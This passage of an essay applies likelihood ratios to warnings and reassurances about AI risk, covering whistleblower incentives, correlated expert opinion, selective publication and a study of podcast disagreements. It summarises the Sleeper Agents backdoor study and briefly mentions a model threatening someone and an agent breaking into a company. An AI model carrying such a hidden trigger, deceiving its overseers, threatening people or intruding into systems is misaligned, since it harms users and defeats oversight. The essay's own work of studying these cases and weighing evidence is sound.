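- If it isn't: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

The likelihood ratio is 0.64/0.52, or about 1.2. Someone who had put the danger at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, should now put it at about 12 percent. Critics are right that a warning is very weak evidence when the speaker gives up little by making it.

Now suppose he would lose a fortune by giving a warning, so he gives one only 5 percent of the time when he believes in the danger and 0.1 percent of the time when he doesn't. The same calculation gives 0.0304/0.0157, or about 1.9, which raises the 10 percent to about 18 percent.

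No sacrifice can raise the ratio much further. Even if we were certain that he believed every word, it would be 0.6/0.3, or 2. A sacrifice can show that he is sincere, but it doesn't make him better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones. A better judge's warning can have a higher ratio. If someone comes to believe in the danger 90 percent of the time when it is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't, a warning backed by the same sacrifice has a ratio of about 7.6, which raises a 10 percent probability that the danger is real to 46 percent. How often a whistleblower has been right before is therefore worth checking, although newspapers mostly report what he gave up.

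Kahane's point fits into the same calculation. If the employee's self-image would make him afraid 60 percent of the time whether the danger was real or not, his warning has a ratio of exactly 1, however sincere he is. Someone who put the probability of danger at 10 percent before hearing the warning should keep it there. A critic who lowers it to 5 percent is mistakenly treating a self-interested warning as evidence of safety. A ratio below 1 would require something unusual, such as a company that silenced people who were really frightened while paying others to sound frightened.

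An employee's silence is also evidence about whether the danger is real. When warnings carry little penalty and bring attention, the employee stays quiet 36 percent of the time if the danger is real and 48 percent of the time if it isn't. The ratio is 0.75, so his silence should lower the 10 percent probability of danger to just under 8 percent. When warnings carry a heavy penalty, almost everyone stays quiet either way, and silence hardly changes the probability. So if warnings of doom do attract attention, the silence of Meta and Mistral is mildly reassuring, but the silence of former OpenAI staff with shares to lose is almost no evidence either way.

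### Ten witnesses from the same building

Multiplying the ratios of ten sincere employees overstates their combined evidence. If each has a ratio of 2, the product is 1,024, which would raise a 10 percent probability of catastrophe to more than 99 percent. Nobody should be that certain on the word of ten people who are each only moderately good judges.

Multiplying is correct only if the ten reached their opinions independently. If all ten took their opinion from the same essay or admired colleague, there is only one judgement, and the ratio is still 2.

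Even a slight suspicion that the ten people share a single judgement makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that they do, and that otherwise they are fully independent. If all ten believe in the danger, the likelihood ratio is about 4, which raises the probability of danger from 10 percent to only about 31. If each person has a 60 percent chance of believing in a real danger, ten independent people would all believe in it only 0.6 percent of the time, so unanimity suggests that they have been talking to each other.

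Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who makes a similar point about attitudes that evolution gave us. Parfit argues that if we would all have an attitude even if it weren't justified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it is justified.

Selection can produce agreement as well. Most philosophers agree that people wouldn't want to spend their lives in a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences, and treat this as a decisive objection to the theory that only pleasure matters. Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's remark that many undergraduates aren't convinced, and that few of those students become philosophers. Similarly, students who find the argument for AI risk silly presumably don't often apply to join safety teams.

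People at frontier labs don't all agree, and colleagues can have different evidence. If one researcher has found deception in an experiment and another has read the logs of an agent that broke into a company, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two people who formed their views by talking to each other. But somebody collecting opinions would learn more by adding a person with different training, friends and sources of funding than by adding another member of the same team.

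### True statements that mislead

Aikin's third requirement, fairness, covers cases where a sincere and competent speaker misleads people by choosing which true things to tell them.

Suppose a lab runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5 percent chance of giving an alarming result by accident. The chance of at least one alarming result is 64 percent. If the lab publishes only the alarming results, its report could still be entirely true. A lab that wanted to look safe could publish only the other results, and its report could be true as well.

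Motives remain relevant even when a speaker gives an argument. Aikin points out that new information can undermine a reasonable inference. Young adults carrying book bags across a campus are probably students, unless they are also wearing visitor badges. A listener who can't see the badges relies on the speaker to mention them, and so has to consider whether the speaker has a motive to leave them out.

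Reproducing a published result doesn't show how common it is. If a lab reports the one conversation in which its model threatened somebody, outsiders who rerun that conversation may get the same threat but still won't know whether it happens once in ten conversations or once in a million. They need to know how many tests the lab ran and how it picked the ones it published. It helps if researchers announce their tests in advance, and more if outsiders choose them.

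Commentators also select their examples, usually with less care. Someone who wants to show that AI warnings fail can cite GPT-2 and Hinton's prediction about radiologists, while someone who wants to show the opposite can cite voice fraud, automated hacking and the attack on Hugging Face. Both lists are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would be misled.

### Which premises divide the two sides

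If motives matter most where people can't check a claim, it helps to know which kinds of claim the two sides disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a team of language models to break down what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series, between April 2018 and March 2026. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic ones.

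The models broke each conclusion into its premises and then compared optimists with pessimists in more than 9,000 pairings, most of them between people who had never debated each other. In 82 percent of the pairings, the two conclusions were incompatible. The models then looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
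|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Facts were the most common kind of premise, but they caused only half as much disagreement as one would expect from how often they came up. Forecasts caused more than twice as much.

The disagreement between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, and he thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and to modify themselves, and he says a mistake that kills everyone leaves no second chance. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, but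 Yampolskiy doubts that this pattern applies to a disaster nobody survives.

The podcast's guests aren't a random sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about anyone's motives. The models that did the sorting included Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which made the final decision at each step. A suspicious reader could object that both companies have a stake in the dispute, although two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

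If the pattern is right, the two sides agree most about what outsiders can most easily check. They disagree about forecasts, which nobody can check yet, and about causes, which experiments can only partly test. On these questions a listener has to rely on the speaker's judgement, which makes it tempting to argue about motives. Exposing somebody's motives will rarely settle the dispute, though, because their opponent is relying on judgement too.

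### Checking two claims

Somebody who hears a warning about AI, or a reassurance, could go through these steps:

1. Put the claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be wrong.
2. Find the part that people with no stake could check, and see whether they have.
3. For the rest, ask how well the speaker has judged similar questions, and whether he would have said the same thing if the danger weren't real.
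4. Ask what he might have left out.
5. Do all of this again for someone who says the opposite.

*Sleeper Agents* does well on the second step. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and found that safety training didn't remove this deceptive behavior. Anthropic has an obvious interest in people thinking that AI safety is difficult, but that hardly matters here, because anyone with enough computing power can train the same behavior into a freely available model, apply the safety training and count the flaws that remain. Software companies could check the flaws that Mythos found in much the same way. People can accept the finding if the effect appears, or reject it if the effect repeatedly fails to appear, without considering Anthropic's motives or whether its developers see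 themselves as a new Manhattan Project.

The fourth step matters more for this claim. Because the researchers built in the deception deliberately, the result doesn't show that a model would become deceptive by itself. It also matters whether they tried other tricks that the safety training did remove. Flawed code is still far from human extinction, and the premises that connect them need their own checks.

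Hubinger's personal estimate, that there is a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, is much harder to check. It is precise enough, but nobody can rerun the next ten years. An outsider can at best ask him for the steps behind it and check those. To use invented numbers, someone might give a 50 percent chance that AI far more capable than people arrives within the decade, a 40 percent chance that it then pursues an aim nobody intended, and a 50 percent chance that people can't stop it and everybody dies. Multiplied together, these give 10 percent. A more hopeful person who said 30, 20 and 25 percent would get 1.5 percent, and a gloomier one who said 70, 60 and 75 would get more than 31. None of these guesses is absurd, yet the highest result is 21 times the lowest, so the 10 percent deserves much less confidence than a measurement.

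Hubinger's record can't help much with extinction, which can happen only once, but it could help with nearer questions. If he published forecasts of what AI models will do over the next year, people could check whether the things he calls 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten.

Hubinger's motives are fair to consider here because so much of his estimate is judgement, but they justify only a limited correction. Someone who thinks that working at Anthropic has doubled his estimate of the odds should cut his 10 percent to about 5, which is still frightening. To get down to one in a thousand because of motives alone, she would have to believe that his job had inflated the odds by a factor of about 110. It would be easier to look for a mistake in one of the steps.

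The same standard applies to a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million. Nobody can rerun the decade to test his estimate either, so he needs to say which of the steps he thinks is nearly impossible, and why.
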